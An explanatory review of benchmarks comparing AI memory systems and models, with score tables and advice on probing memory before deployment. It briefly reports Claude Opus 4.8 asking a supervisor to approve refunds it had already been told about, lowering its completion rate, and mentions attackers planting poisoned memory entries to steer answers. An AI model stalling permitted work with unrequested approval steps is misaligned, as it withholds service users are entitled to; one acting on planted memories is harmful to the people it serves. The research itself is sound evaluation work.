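Gemma kept more project decisions than any of the other seven models but had the shortest half-life on research figures. GPT-4o had the largest error on running totals, although it came second on half-life.

The coding scenario included four Claude models, all running in Claude Code. Each built a small note-taking program over ten blocks of work, which included a change to the data format and, later, a move of the notes into a database.

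| Model | Code tests passed | Facts kept in its files | Similar facts told apart | Facts recalled when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship, passed fewer code tests than the much smaller Haiku 4.5 but was far better at telling similar facts apart. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.5 both average 0.75 across the four columns, though Opus 4.7 is 27 points ahead on similar facts and 13 points behind on code.

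Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on the same average and is within 0.07 of the best score in every column of the table. No model leads in every column, but a buyer who chose by the average would still have got a good all-rounder.

The code column is also a doubtful measure of memory. Zhu and colleagues list it under compression because an agent that forgets the data format writes code that fails, but an agent can fail the same tests by writing poor code. In a follow-up, they changed Opus 4.7's standing instructions to require at least two file reads before each answer. Its recall rose from 0.68 to 0.91, above the 0.82 that the older Opus 4.6 had scored with the original instructions. Its pass rate on code tests rose only from 0.65 to 0.70, against 0.87 for Opus 4.6. So Opus 4.7's recall was poor largely because it didn't consult its notes, while most of the gap on code had another cause.

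All seven set-ups in the coding scenario kept more facts in their files than they later recalled. GPT-4o-mini, running in OpenHands, scored 0.85 for what was in its files and 0.15 for recall. AgingBench's documentation attributes this gap to agents not looking things up.

### Ten sessions were too few

Most of these runs lasted 8 to 12 sessions and totaled about 40,000 tokens, roughly a third of one LongMemEval-S history. Forgetting was already visible at that length. In the mixed scenario, three models recalled an average of 47% of facts after a gap of one session and 15% after a gap of eight to ten. But a difference between two set-ups in such short runs may not hold in longer ones.

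One longer experiment shows how misleading the short runs can be. GPT-4o summarised research reports under two sets of instructions, one short and the other more detailed and meant to preserve specific values. The table shows the share of key terms that remained.

| Sessions | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
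| 200 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

After 8 sessions, the detailed instructions seem to work well against compression loss. After 100 sessions, they reduce the loss by only 12 points, and the summary has lost more than four-fifths of the terms with or without them.

Scores also varied widely between repeat runs. In the software engineering scenario, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.23 across different generated histories. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, so this standard deviation was as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Many of the ranking changes in the first version could therefore be due to chance.

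Some measures were also crude. The software engineering score gave full marks to a reply that contained 30% of the longer words in the previous design notes. Several columns didn't isolate the mechanism they were meant to measure. For example, plain recall of earlier facts counted as a measure of interference.

### Why the comparison moved from models to memory systems

The May results had already suggested that the model was not the main factor. Zhu and colleagues note on their project page that changing the summary instructions altered the half-life on research figures more than any change of model did. In the short runs, GPT-4o's score fell to half its starting value after 7.6 sessions with the short instructions, but never fell that far with the detailed ones.

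With the detailed instructions, GPT-4o kept a 0.77 share of project decisions, up from 0.50, but the small model Qwen3-8B kept 0.30, down from 0.46. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a weak model may write a less faithful summary when it has more instructions to follow.

A ranking of models by memory therefore depends on the software they run with, which in the first version usually kept a single summary. The conclusion that "model selection is mechanism-specific" comes from that set-up. The first version didn't test Mem0 or MemoryOS, so the conclusion doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

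The November version tests ten memory systems, including plain passage retrieval, Mem0, LightMem, MemoryOS, SimpleMem and a notebook that the model manages itself. Zhu and colleagues ran them in six scenarios with six models from two families. The main histories have 50 sessions, and some have 200. They plant facts in conversations on the scenario's theme and still score by rule, without a judge model. The claim that rankings change with the mechanism remains in this version, but it is now about memory systems.

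### One loss for each mechanism

The rebuilt benchmark gives each system one loss score per mechanism, and lower is better. The compression and maintenance losses count facts missing from the store, and the interference and revision losses count wrong replies.

Two systems that use GPT-6-luna as their internal model show what a single average would hide. In Consolidating, a model repeatedly rewrites and condenses its notes. MemoryOS, a published system, keeps far more.

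| | Consolidating | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| Compression loss | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Revision loss | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Mean of all four losses | 0.29 | 0.27 |

By the end, Consolidating had lost nearly every fact the user stated and never changed. MemoryOS still had all of them, but when a fact had changed, it usually answered with a different version. The other two losses add up to about 0.15 for Consolidating and 0.23 for MemoryOS, which brings their means within 0.02 of each other. On a leaderboard that showed only the means, the two would look nearly equal.

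The better choice for a buyer depends on how often the facts change. MemoryOS leads by 0.97 on compression, and Consolidating leads by 0.81 on revision. If we ignore the other two losses, MemoryOS is better when unchanged facts get more than about 45.5% of the weight, which is 0.81 / (0.97 + 0.81).

| Weight on unchanged facts | Consolidating | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 45.5% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
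| 80% | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Consolidating has the lower loss for an assistant that mostly tracks stock levels or a patient's current doses, and MemoryOS has the lower loss for one that mostly has to remember birthdays, allergies and the names of relatives. Near the break-even point, both fail on almost half of the total weight, so neither is a sensible choice.

### What the losses leave out

That calculation assumes that a loss of 0.5 on compression is as bad as a loss of 0.5 on revision. The four losses aren't on one scale, so the exact figure of 45% isn't very meaningful.

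Compression loss measures whether facts are in the store, not whether the search finds them. MemoryOS could therefore score 0.00 and still answer questions about unchanged facts incorrectly. For instance, it named the wrong bank for the user's budget app, although its store held the right one.

Revision loss has a different gap, because it counts only replies that give another version of the fact. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question about a changed fact would score 0.00, the best possible score. Consolidating scored 0.04, so it rarely gave an outdated value, but it may not have known the current one. A system that has forgotten almost everything would also score low, because it has few old values left to give.

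Interference loss covers only the facts a system still has. Suppose one system keeps 10 facts out of 100 and answers questions about all 10 correctly throughout. Another keeps all 100 and answers every question correctly at first, but only 80 at the end. The first has an interference loss of 0 and the second 0.20, although the second answers eight times as many questions correctly at the end.

A bad memory can look good on maintenance for a similar reason. In the first version, Zhu and colleagues deleted the conversation history partway through the mixed scenario. Qwen3-8B's score rose slightly afterwards, by 0.04, which they put down to its recall being so low already that it had almost nothing to lose. (The first version's maintenance figures mostly come from such deletions and the rebuilt version's from replacing the internal model, so the two can't be compared.)

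The four losses are more useful side by side than averaged, because they are shares of different groups of facts and a high value for one can lower another.

### Strong systems trade places less

Consolidating and MemoryOS are extreme cases. Results were less extreme with a different internal model, Claude Haiku 5.5 (a successor to Haiku 4.5). With that model, the self-managed notebook and SimpleMem both came close to the lowest loss on all four mechanisms, so a buyer could choose either without first deciding how much weight to give changed facts.

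This limits the claim that the best system depends on the deployment. The claim holds well for systems with a serious weakness, which several widely used designs have, but it matters less once a buyer has found a system without one. Similarly, in the coding results from the first version, Sonnet 4.6 was near the top of every column, while the order of the models around it changed from column to column.

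The result also depends on which model was paired with the notebook. A notebook run on a cheaper model might produce a very different memory, like the one from which GPT-4o-mini deleted the user's favourite brand.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Zhu and colleagues found that a system that has lost a fact may decline to answer or may confidently give a competing value, such as "LushLuxe". They also found that monitoring the replies alone can miss the second failure, because the wrong value looks just like a correct answer in the transcript.

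In the first version, the testers counted how many of the personal assistant's replies broke one of the user's rules, such as no meetings before 10 a.m. That count stayed near zero for the whole run. They also checked whether replies contained the right specific values, such as the dollar limit on a budget. By the final session, the eight models got only 37% to 67% of those right. The assistant still talked sensibly about budgets and preferences after it had lost the figures, so a company that monitored only for broken rules would not have noticed the loss.

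The clearest case involved running totals. AgingBench's documentation describes a run in which Llama 3.1 8B reported a balance of $893 for nine sessions while the true balance fell to $76. The exact amount made its replies look more accurate than they were.

Zhu and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping a small separate record of each total, updating it with ordinary arithmetic, and putting it at the top of the agent's memory. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini over 20 sessions, with two generated histories.

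| Summary instructions | Average error without the record | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 221 | 166 |
| Detailed | 239 | 117 |

The detailed instructions alone didn't reduce the error, but the separate record cut it by a quarter to a half. The test overstated how well this repair works, because the generated text carried hidden labels marking every change to a total, and real users don't label their spending. Even when the model was given the correct total, its answers were off by 117 on average, so part of the problem was in reading the total rather than storing it.

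Another attempted repair, in which a model rewrote the whole history of summaries more carefully once the error passed a threshold, did worse. The average error was 167, against 126 when the testers made the same changes only to later sessions. A model can't restore a detail by rewriting a summary that no longer contains it, and each rewrite may lose more. Zhu and colleagues drew the same warning from the rebuilt version. Rewriting, merging and deleting notes keeps memory within its size limit, but it can also remove things the system knew.

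### What a stronger model repairs

Developers often switch to a better model when an assistant forgets things. In the rebuilt benchmark, a better model reduced the losses of systems in which the model itself handles memory, such as by reading the full history or managing its own notebook. It did not fix plain retrieval or systems that keep rewriting their memory.

Ordinary software runs the retrieval search, so if the search misses the remark about the user's bank, even the best model never sees it. *EvalMem*'s results on LoCoMo fit this explanation, since a stronger model there reduced errors in using evidence much more than errors in finding it.

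The result for rewriting is less obvious, because a language model does the rewriting and we might expect a better model to do it better. A likely explanation is that the summary's length limit forces even a good model to leave out most details.

The stage at fault can also differ between models in the same system. In the first version, Zhu and colleagues compared error rates for three models in three scenarios, and most fell between 0.60 and 0.82. In the notebook scenario, GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all failures to write facts down, while a Llama model often had the facts in its files but failed to find them. Fixing the notebook for one model might do little for the other.

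### Questions and tasks

Zhu and colleagues wrote some of their tests both as direct questions and as task requests, and systems did worse on the task requests. A user could ask for their library membership number, but more often they will ask the assistant to renew the membership, and the assistant has to realise that it needs the number.

The first version has a good example of the harder form. The user says early on that they want to spend $50 to $75 on presents for a friend called Quinn. Later they say "I need a gift for Quinn's birthday. Any ideas?" A good reply stays within that range, even though the user doesn't mention money again. A search for "gift" and "Quinn" might find the limit, while one for "birthday ideas" might not. Even with the limit in the prompt, the model has to recognize that it applies. The agent in MemoryArena that bought the wrong wall mount had the same difficulty.

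The four losses probably understate how many memory errors an assistant will make if it mostly carries out requests, because most of AgingBench's tests ask for a name or a number and only some have a task form. The gap between the two forms also has a different cause from the gap between two stores. If a system answers "What is my limit for Quinn's present?" correctly and then suggests a $200 watch, its store is fine, and cleaning up the notes won't help.

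### Planted facts and smaller models

AgingBench's histories are synthetic, and the conversations around the planted facts recur across them, so the number of questions overstates the amount of evidence, as it does with LoCoMo's ten conversations. Zhu and colleagues also used particular model families to help write and check the material, which may make it easier for models from those families to read. They acknowledge that a small share of the questions and marks are still wrong.

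The pace is also artificial, because the benchmark packs many changes and many confusable names into each history to strain memory. A real user might take years to mention twelve other people's library numbers. The losses are therefore useful for comparing systems under stress, but they aren't forecasts of how often an assistant will be wrong in its first year. Zhu and colleagues say the results still need to be compared with records from deployed systems.

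None of the six models in the rebuilt version is a frontier model. This matters for the main claim because the gaps between good systems were already small with Haiku 5.5 and could be even smaller with a stronger model. The losses from retrieval and rewriting are less likely to shrink, since a better model didn't fix them.

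## Do other studies find that the ranking changes?

Most other studies find that it does. The order of memory systems changes when the kind of task changes, when the history grows, or when the score penalises extra searches or outdated answers. Several of the reported changes are small enough to be due to chance, though, and changing the answering model affects the order much less.

### Remembering, recommending and reasoning

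The clearest reversal comes from the Memora benchmark. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) simulated ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month and three months. The longest version averages almost 2,000 sessions per person. Some questions ask for stored information, such as a to-do list. Others ask for a suggestion that fits the user's current tastes, or for something the system has to work out, such as how much of a grocery budget remains.

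GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for all six memory systems. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the three history lengths.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50.8 | 42.3 | 18.3 | 37.1 |
| Nemori | 47.7 | 46.8 | 8.4 | 34.3 |
| MemoryOS | 35.6 | 51.7 | 10.7 | 32.7 |
| MemoBase | 26.3 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 30.9 |
| A-Mem | 51.5 | 35.8 | 3.0 | 30.1 |
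| Mem0 | 27.1 | 42.4 | 6.0 | 25.2 |

MemoBase and A-Mem have almost the same mean, but A-Mem is 25 points ahead on remembering and MemoBase is 22 points ahead on recommending. The six systems rank in nearly opposite orders on the two tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.83 (−1 would be an exact reversal).

Uddin and colleagues suggest that a memory system can miss part of the evidence and still make an acceptable recommendation, because many suggestions can be acceptable. They also read 25 wrong answers for each task, taken from the best memory system on that task. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, while incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 remembering errors and all 25 reasoning errors.

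LangMem has the highest total at every history length, so a buyer with mixed needs could reasonably pick it. But it scored lowest of the six on recommending in the three-month version.

*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* also reports that the ranking depends on the task, but its evidence is much weaker. All its authors are affiliated with MemoryLake, one of the four systems compared. The first three columns below show the number of completed tasks, and the last shows the share of added conditions met in 30 group trips.

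| System | Maths (of 40) | Physics (of 20) | Web search (of 20) | Travel conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLake | 9 | 12 | 4 | 43.0% |
| Mem0 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 27.2% |
| Passage retrieval | 7 | 8 | 2 | 45.7% |
| Full history | 5 | 9 | 2 | 53.1% |

MemoryLake came first in maths, physics and search, and the full history came first in travel. Most of the gaps are tiny. MemoryLake solved three more physics problems than the full history, a lead that couldn't reach significance in a paired test even if the full history solved no problem that MemoryLake missed ($p = 0.25$ at best). When the MemoryLake team ran the same 20 searches under a different output limit, MemoryLake's score moved between four and three, a difference equal to its lead over Mem0.

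Mem0's search score also depends on a change the testers made for no other system. Its service rejects any entry longer than 100,000 tokens, and the log of one search step could be twice that long. Without the change, Mem0 never reached a final question and scored 0 of 20. After the testers shortened the logs to fit, it scored 3.

### Longer histories

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) reports a reversal called the tenure crossover, in which the best memory design depends on how long the user has had the assistant. A program first drew up each invented user's life, including the dates between which each fact was true, and a language model then turned it into chats and emails. The main test followed six users for nine weeks, with questions after weeks 3, 6 and 9. Each score comes from 324 answers.

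| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Graph of facts and their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Similarity search over stored records | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The summary was 5 points ahead of the graph at week 3 and 12 points behind at week 9. Spencer attributes this to the size limit forcing old facts out of the summary. On 54 answers about the earliest facts, the summary's score fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%.

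That explains less than a third of the 17-point swing. On the other 270 answers, the summary got 211 right at week 3 and 215 at week 9, while the graph went from 195 to 239. The summary's forgetting can't account for the graph's improvement, so something about the graph or the later questions must have helped it.

The sample of six users is also very small. The swing favoured the graph for five of them and was zero for the sixth, which gives $p = 0.063$. When a second judge model re-marked every answer, the swing favoured the graph for all six, with $p = 0.031$. That is the lowest value possible with six users, since six fair coins have a 1 in 32 chance of all landing the same way.

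The histories are also short. At week 9, the full history was about 5,200 tokens, roughly a twentieth of a LongMemEval-S history. When a summary falls behind depends on its size limit and on how much the user talks, so it won't necessarily happen at nine weeks in other products.

The layered system, which puts a summary on top of the graph and adds a search for each question, ranked near the top throughout. Its week-9 lead over the full history disappeared under the second judge, which marked 260 of the layered system's answers right and 272 of the full history's. Spencer has released this design as an open-source library.

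A second study found a reversal at much greater length. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, kept the sessions that contained the evidence and added up to 400 irrelevant ones, so that the average history grew from 4,200 tokens to about a million. They compared HippoRAG, which searches a graph of memories once per question, with LiCoMemory, which lets the agent search repeatedly. An answer counted only if it was right and the agent had made no more than two calls to memory. These are the LongMemEval scores, each from 2,000 runs:

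| Answering model | HippoRAG, none added | LiCoMemory, none added | HippoRAG, 400 added | LiCoMemory, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | **78.2%** | 53.5% | **58.2%** | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | **82.6%** | 78.6% | 63.5% | **78.5%** |
| Qwen3-235B | **84.8%** | 81.4% | 68.8% | **80.1%** |

With the two larger models, HippoRAG started 3 to 4 points ahead and ended 11 to 15 points behind. The margins of error are about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. HippoRAG returned a fixed number of passages, so adding irrelevant sessions meant more candidates for the same number of places.

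On LoCoMo, the same additions lowered each system's score by at most 3.2 points, and the ranking did not change. Shao and colleagues had only 282 questions per setting there, with margins of error of about 6 points, so they could have missed a small reversal but not one as large as that seen on LongMemEval.

### When searches are limited

The two-call rule can decide the winner by itself. With Qwen3-8B and 400 added sessions, Shao and colleagues scored the same completed runs in four ways:

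| What counts as a success | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, any number of calls | 58.15% | **63.10%** |
| Right answer within two calls | **58.15%** | 52.20% |
| Right answer within three calls | **58.15%** | 53.60% |
| Right answer within five calls | 58.15% | **63.10%** |

HippoRAG always makes one call, so its score stays the same however many calls are allowed. For 10.9% of all questions, LiCoMemory needed at least three calls to get the right answer. If each call costs money or keeps a customer waiting, HippoRAG may be the better product despite its lower accuracy.

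However, Shao and colleagues applied the limit after the runs, so the agent didn't know about it. A run with a third call counted as a failure even if the agent could have answered after the second. In their earlier runs, which allowed fewer steps, the agent with Qwen3-8B never made more than two calls and still answered 61.5% of questions correctly, averaged over the five history lengths.

The researchers then reran the questions on which the agent had made exactly two calls, this time allowing more steps. Accuracy rose only to 63.2%, while the two-call score fell to 52.8% because many runs now went past the limit. LiCoMemory's two-call score hardly changes with history length, so an agent that had to stop after two calls would probably have matched or beaten HippoRAG's 58.15%. The ranking therefore reverses for a company that discards slow runs, but probably not for one that tells its agent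 when to stop.

### Penalties for outdated information

LongMemEval's judge accepts a reply that includes an old value as long as it also gives the new one. Uddin and colleagues take marks off for this. Each Memora question has a list of facts that the reply must include and a list of outdated facts that it must leave out. Their forgetting-aware score is

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}},$$

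where MPA is the share of required facts that the reply includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and the two $N$s are the lengths of the lists. Suppose a reply about a dose must include 20 mg and must not include 10 mg, so that $\lambda = 0.5$. "20 mg" scores 1, a reply that offers both doses scores 0.5, and "10 mg" scores 0.

In the one-month version, the penalty reordered the middle of the table. The scores add up the three tasks, so the maximum is 300.

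| System | Before the penalty | Penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 132.2 | 31.1 | 101.1 |
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 28.4 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 29.5 | 82.5 |
| MemoBase | 107.2 | 21.6 | 85.6 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| Mem0 | 78.6 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

Nemori moved from fifth to second after the penalty for outdated information because it repeated less of it. LangMem stayed first and Mem0 stayed last. Nemori trailed MemoryOS by 7.4 points out of 300 before the penalty and led by 5.6 after it. Both gaps are about two points on a 100-point scale, and with 150 questions about ten people, a different sample could easily change their order. The difference in penalties is larger and more informative, since MemoryOS lost 28.4 points and Nemori lost 15.4.

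A stale memory does more harm when the assistant acts on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for jobs such as refunding a customer or changing a server setting. The user mentions a necessary detail in an earlier session and, in the hardest tasks, changes it in a later one. A program checks whether the agent took the right action. Without memory, the agent completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions in the first two rounds of testing.

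In the IT operations tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the better memory depended on whether the detail had changed:

| Memory | One fact needed | Several facts needed | One fact, later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over past sessions | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Store of facts that overwrites old values | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The search returned old and new values together, without showing which was current. The fact store kept only the latest value, but the model that filled it missed many details. An earlier version with hand-written extraction rules had scored 1.00 on tasks needing several facts, so the 0.40 score reflects one way of building a fact store, not the whole design.

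Embedding search scores also varied widely, so a buyer who ran the test once could have judged the method very good or very poor. For changed facts in customer support, it scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 on three generated sets of the same kind of task. Across three agent models and three kinds of work, its average ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

Its rank was much steadier. The fact store and a rewritten summary both beat embedding search on changed facts in all nine combinations of model and work. The summary scored between 0.80 and 1.00 because the model rewrote it after every session and kept the newest value. This fits AgingBench, where a system that keeps condensing its notes rarely gave outdated values. But MERIT's histories last only four to six sessions, so the summary had little to leave out. In longer tests, summaries lost facts that had never changed.

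### Privacy and security

A memory system can remember well and still reveal a user's health problem in a message to their employer. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on five benchmarks of performance, four of privacy and user control, and one of security. They also measured running costs throughout. They report the results side by side, without an overall score.

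They found that no system led on every performance benchmark, and that a system could perform well and still have poor privacy, user control and security. A buyer therefore can't infer the privacy ranking from the performance ranking, although this doesn't prove that any two particular systems change places.

The team also tested rules that filter what a system stores or returns. Filtering what the system returned reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agent less helpful. Both kinds of filter made the agent harder to mislead with poisoned memories, which are entries an attacker plants to steer later answers.

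A system can get a high privacy score by remembering nothing. Goel and colleagues address this in a test where the user forbids the system to keep one category of fact, such as health. They average the share of forbidden facts that the system doesn't return and the share of permitted facts that it does. A system that stores nothing gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. A system that ignores the rule and returns everything also scores 50%.

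In the shorter-history version of Spencer's test, the most accurate memory system repeated claims from deceptive emails that a less accurate one did not. The test included 14 questions based on emails that made false or manipulative claims, such as an invented debt. The layered system scored 96.8% but repeated the claim as fact on two of the 14. The graph scored 93.2% and repeated none, probably because it stored each claim with the name of whoever made it. The full transcript, which also preserves the sender, repeated none either. Two failures out of 14 are too few to show that the graph is safer, and none of the emails came from an attacker who was adapting to the system.

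### Does the order survive a new answering model?

Other studies usually find that it does, although the benefit of memory can change a lot. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran 40 of MemoryArena's shopping tasks with three answering models, three times each. They included an agent without memory, which the original MemoryArena comparison lacked. They ran the tasks with their own software and used a judge model to mark each of the six steps, so their scores aren't comparable with MemoryArena's. The table gives the average share of steps passed.

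| Answering model | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | **0.343** | 0.303 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | **0.378** | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | **0.256** | 0.233 |

Mem0 came first with two models, and Hindsight came first with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But no memory system reliably improved on having no memory with Gemini, so that change of order is probably noise. The change in benefit is better supported. Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score, raised Claude Opus 4.8's by about a quarter and did nothing for Gemini. (Hindsight's result with GPT-5.5 is unreliable, because in every run the test software fell back at least once on a simple word-matching search.)

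*EvalMem* has the strongest evidence that rankings hold. Its seven memory systems kept almost the same order with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B, with rank correlations of at least 0.929. The correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ is the change in each system's position. With seven systems, 0.929 means that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. On LoCoMo, changing from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 swapped only the top two systems, which were less than half a point apart with either model. That gives 0.964.

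The same tests also show what happens when the model stays the same and the benchmark changes. These are the positions by accuracy:

| System | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 | DynaMem-Bench, GPT-4o-mini | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiMem | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| O-Mem | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EverMemOS | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| MemOS | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| MemBox | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| MemoryOS | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
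| GAM | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With GPT-4o-mini throughout, the correlation between LoCoMo and DynaMem-Bench is 0.929, but between LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S it is only 0.32. Between DynaMem-Bench and LongMemEval-S it is 0, so a system's position on one doesn't help predict its position on the other. MemOS scored 6.9 points higher than MemBox on LoCoMo but 12 points lower on LongMemEval-S, a gap too large to put down to chance. O-Mem ranked first or second on every benchmark, so it is the safest choice of the seven systems for a buyer who doesn't know what the work will be.

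The high correlations are therefore good evidence that a comparison of memory systems keeps some value when the answering model changes. They don't contradict the evidence that the ranking depends on the task. They also cover only three models, none of them at the frontier, and *EvalMem* doesn't make clear whether changing the answering model also changed the model that writes the memories. In AgingBench, stronger models helped some designs much more than others, so the ranking could change across a wider range of models.

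### Rankings of models

Rankings of language models may be steadier than rankings of the software around them. Shao and colleagues tested the three Qwen3 models with both HippoRAG and LiCoMemory. The models always ranked from largest to smallest on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, with and without the 400 added sessions.

In a study of how well models follow instructions through long dialogues, the ranking of models also barely changed. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.81 between early and late turns and 0.90 between categories. Roughly nine pairs in ten therefore kept their order in the first comparison, and 19 in 20 in the second. This is evidence against every model having its own pattern of strengths at each length and in each category. The study doesn't test memory systems, though, and following an instruction within one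 dialogue doesn't require a system to store it and find it again in a later session.

We would expect results like these if one general ability explained most of the differences between models, but none of the memory studies here measures how much it explains. If it explains a lot, a model's overall strength is a sensible starting point for choosing one, and separate tests of each failure mechanism will mostly help to distinguish models of similar overall strength. This reasoning doesn't apply to memory systems, because they differ in design. For example, a system that overwrites old facts is not simply a stronger or weaker version of one that keeps everything. The LongMemEval-S column in the table above is hard to reconcile with a single scale of quality for memory systems.

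Memory software can also change how models rank. In Waseem and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 ranked last of three models without memory and second with Mem0. In Shao and colleagues' test with Mem0 and no added sessions, the smallest Qwen3 model had the best two-call score, at 43.6%, and the largest had the worst, at 23.2%. The two larger models each went over the limit in 46% of runs, compared with 4.2% for the smallest.

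A model can also score badly because it is careful. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full record of earlier sessions in the customer support tasks with changed facts. It completed 75% of the tasks, while all three models in their main test completed 100%. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 remembered the new refund amounts and quoted them correctly. It then asked for a supervisor's approval because it had only the customer's word that anyone had agreed to the change.

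## How should memory be tested before a model is chosen for deployment?

A buyer should list the memory errors that would do real harm, test every candidate on each of them, and reject any candidate that falls below a set minimum on any of them. The buyer can then use average scores, cost and speed to help choose among the rest. Each candidate is a combination of answering model, internal model and memory system, because changing any of the three can change the results.

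### The argument, premise by premise

Memory fails through different mechanisms in different deployments, and memory systems differ in which of these mechanisms affect them. An average score doesn't show which ones affect a given system, so buyers have to test for the mechanisms that matter in their own deployment.

An average can hide how a memory system fails. In AgingBench, Consolidating and MemoryOS had almost the same mean loss, although one had lost nearly every unchanged fact and the other had lost none.

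Several independent studies provide strong evidence that systems with serious weaknesses fail in different ways. The evidence for such differences is weaker among the best systems. Two systems that ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to the lowest loss on all four mechanisms. A buyer who finds such a system doesn't have to choose between mechanisms, but finding one requires testing each mechanism.

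The claim that different deployments encounter different mechanisms has the least direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues give plausible examples, but their six scenarios differ only in subject matter. All contain the same mixture of planted facts, changes and look-alikes, so the benchmark can't show that a research assistant encounters fewer changed facts than a personal one. A modest form of the claim is still hard to doubt, since people change their budgets more often than journals change published results. Buyers can also check the claim against their own past requests.

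The argument also assumes that a system that does badly in the test will do badly with real users. This is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues leave checking this against records from deployed systems to future work.

### What four deployments are likely to get wrong

The profiles below follow Zhu and colleagues, and the test questions are invented.

| Deployment | Likely errors | Example of a test question |
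|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Loses details of older papers, confuses similar results | What accuracy did the first paper we read report? |
| Personal assistant | Uses an old budget, diet or schedule | What is my grocery limit now? |
| Company knowledge base | Gives another project's answer or an earlier decision | Which supplier did we finally choose for the Leeds office? |
| Service whose model is regularly replaced | Loses facts when a new model takes over | Any question the old version answered correctly |

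For a research assistant, keeping the original text prevents compression failures but not interference. In AgingBench, plain passage retrieval lost no facts, yet its accuracy on them fell by 37 points between sessions 8 and 50 with GPT-6-luna. The buyer's test should also include a few facts that change, because journals correct and retract papers.

A personal assistant should be tested on whether it updates facts that change and keeps facts that don't. A system that overwrites old information too readily may store the user's latest budget but lose an allergy the user mentioned once. A company knowledge base has both problems at once, because it covers several similar projects, each with its own history of decisions.

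Replacing a model can damage memory more than the new model's general quality suggests. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 condensed a set of notes for 30 sessions before the newer Haiku 5.5 replaced it. By session 50, the loss of early facts was 64 points greater than in a run where Haiku 4.5 continued. In another test, GPT-6-luna took over a notebook from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and the notebook kept 21 points more of its early facts than it would have without the change. The seven systems that search a store of separate entries lost at most 3 points when a model was replaced.

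These tests changed only the model that writes the notes. A company that upgrades its assistant often changes the answering model as well, so it should test both changes together.

### Writing the probes

The people who would deal with the consequences of a model's errors should list the serious ones. For an AI assistant in a pharmacy, that means pharmacists as well as engineers. They should mark which errors are critical before seeing any scores, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a favourite system's weakness doesn't matter.

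Each error then needs a set of probes, which are test questions about facts planted in a long history. To test for outdated doses, the history could have a user take 10 mg of a drug in session 3, take 20 mg from session 12, and mention in session 20 that their husband takes 40 mg of it. If the model is then asked for the user's current dose, "10 mg" suggests an outdated value, "40 mg" suggests confusion with the husband, and "I don't know" suggests that the fact is lost or the search missed it.

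Zhu and colleagues pair each changed fact with a control fact of the same form that never changes. If the system also gets the control wrong, the change probably didn't cause the error. The test set should also include questions that the history can't answer, so that a system loses marks for inventing a dose.

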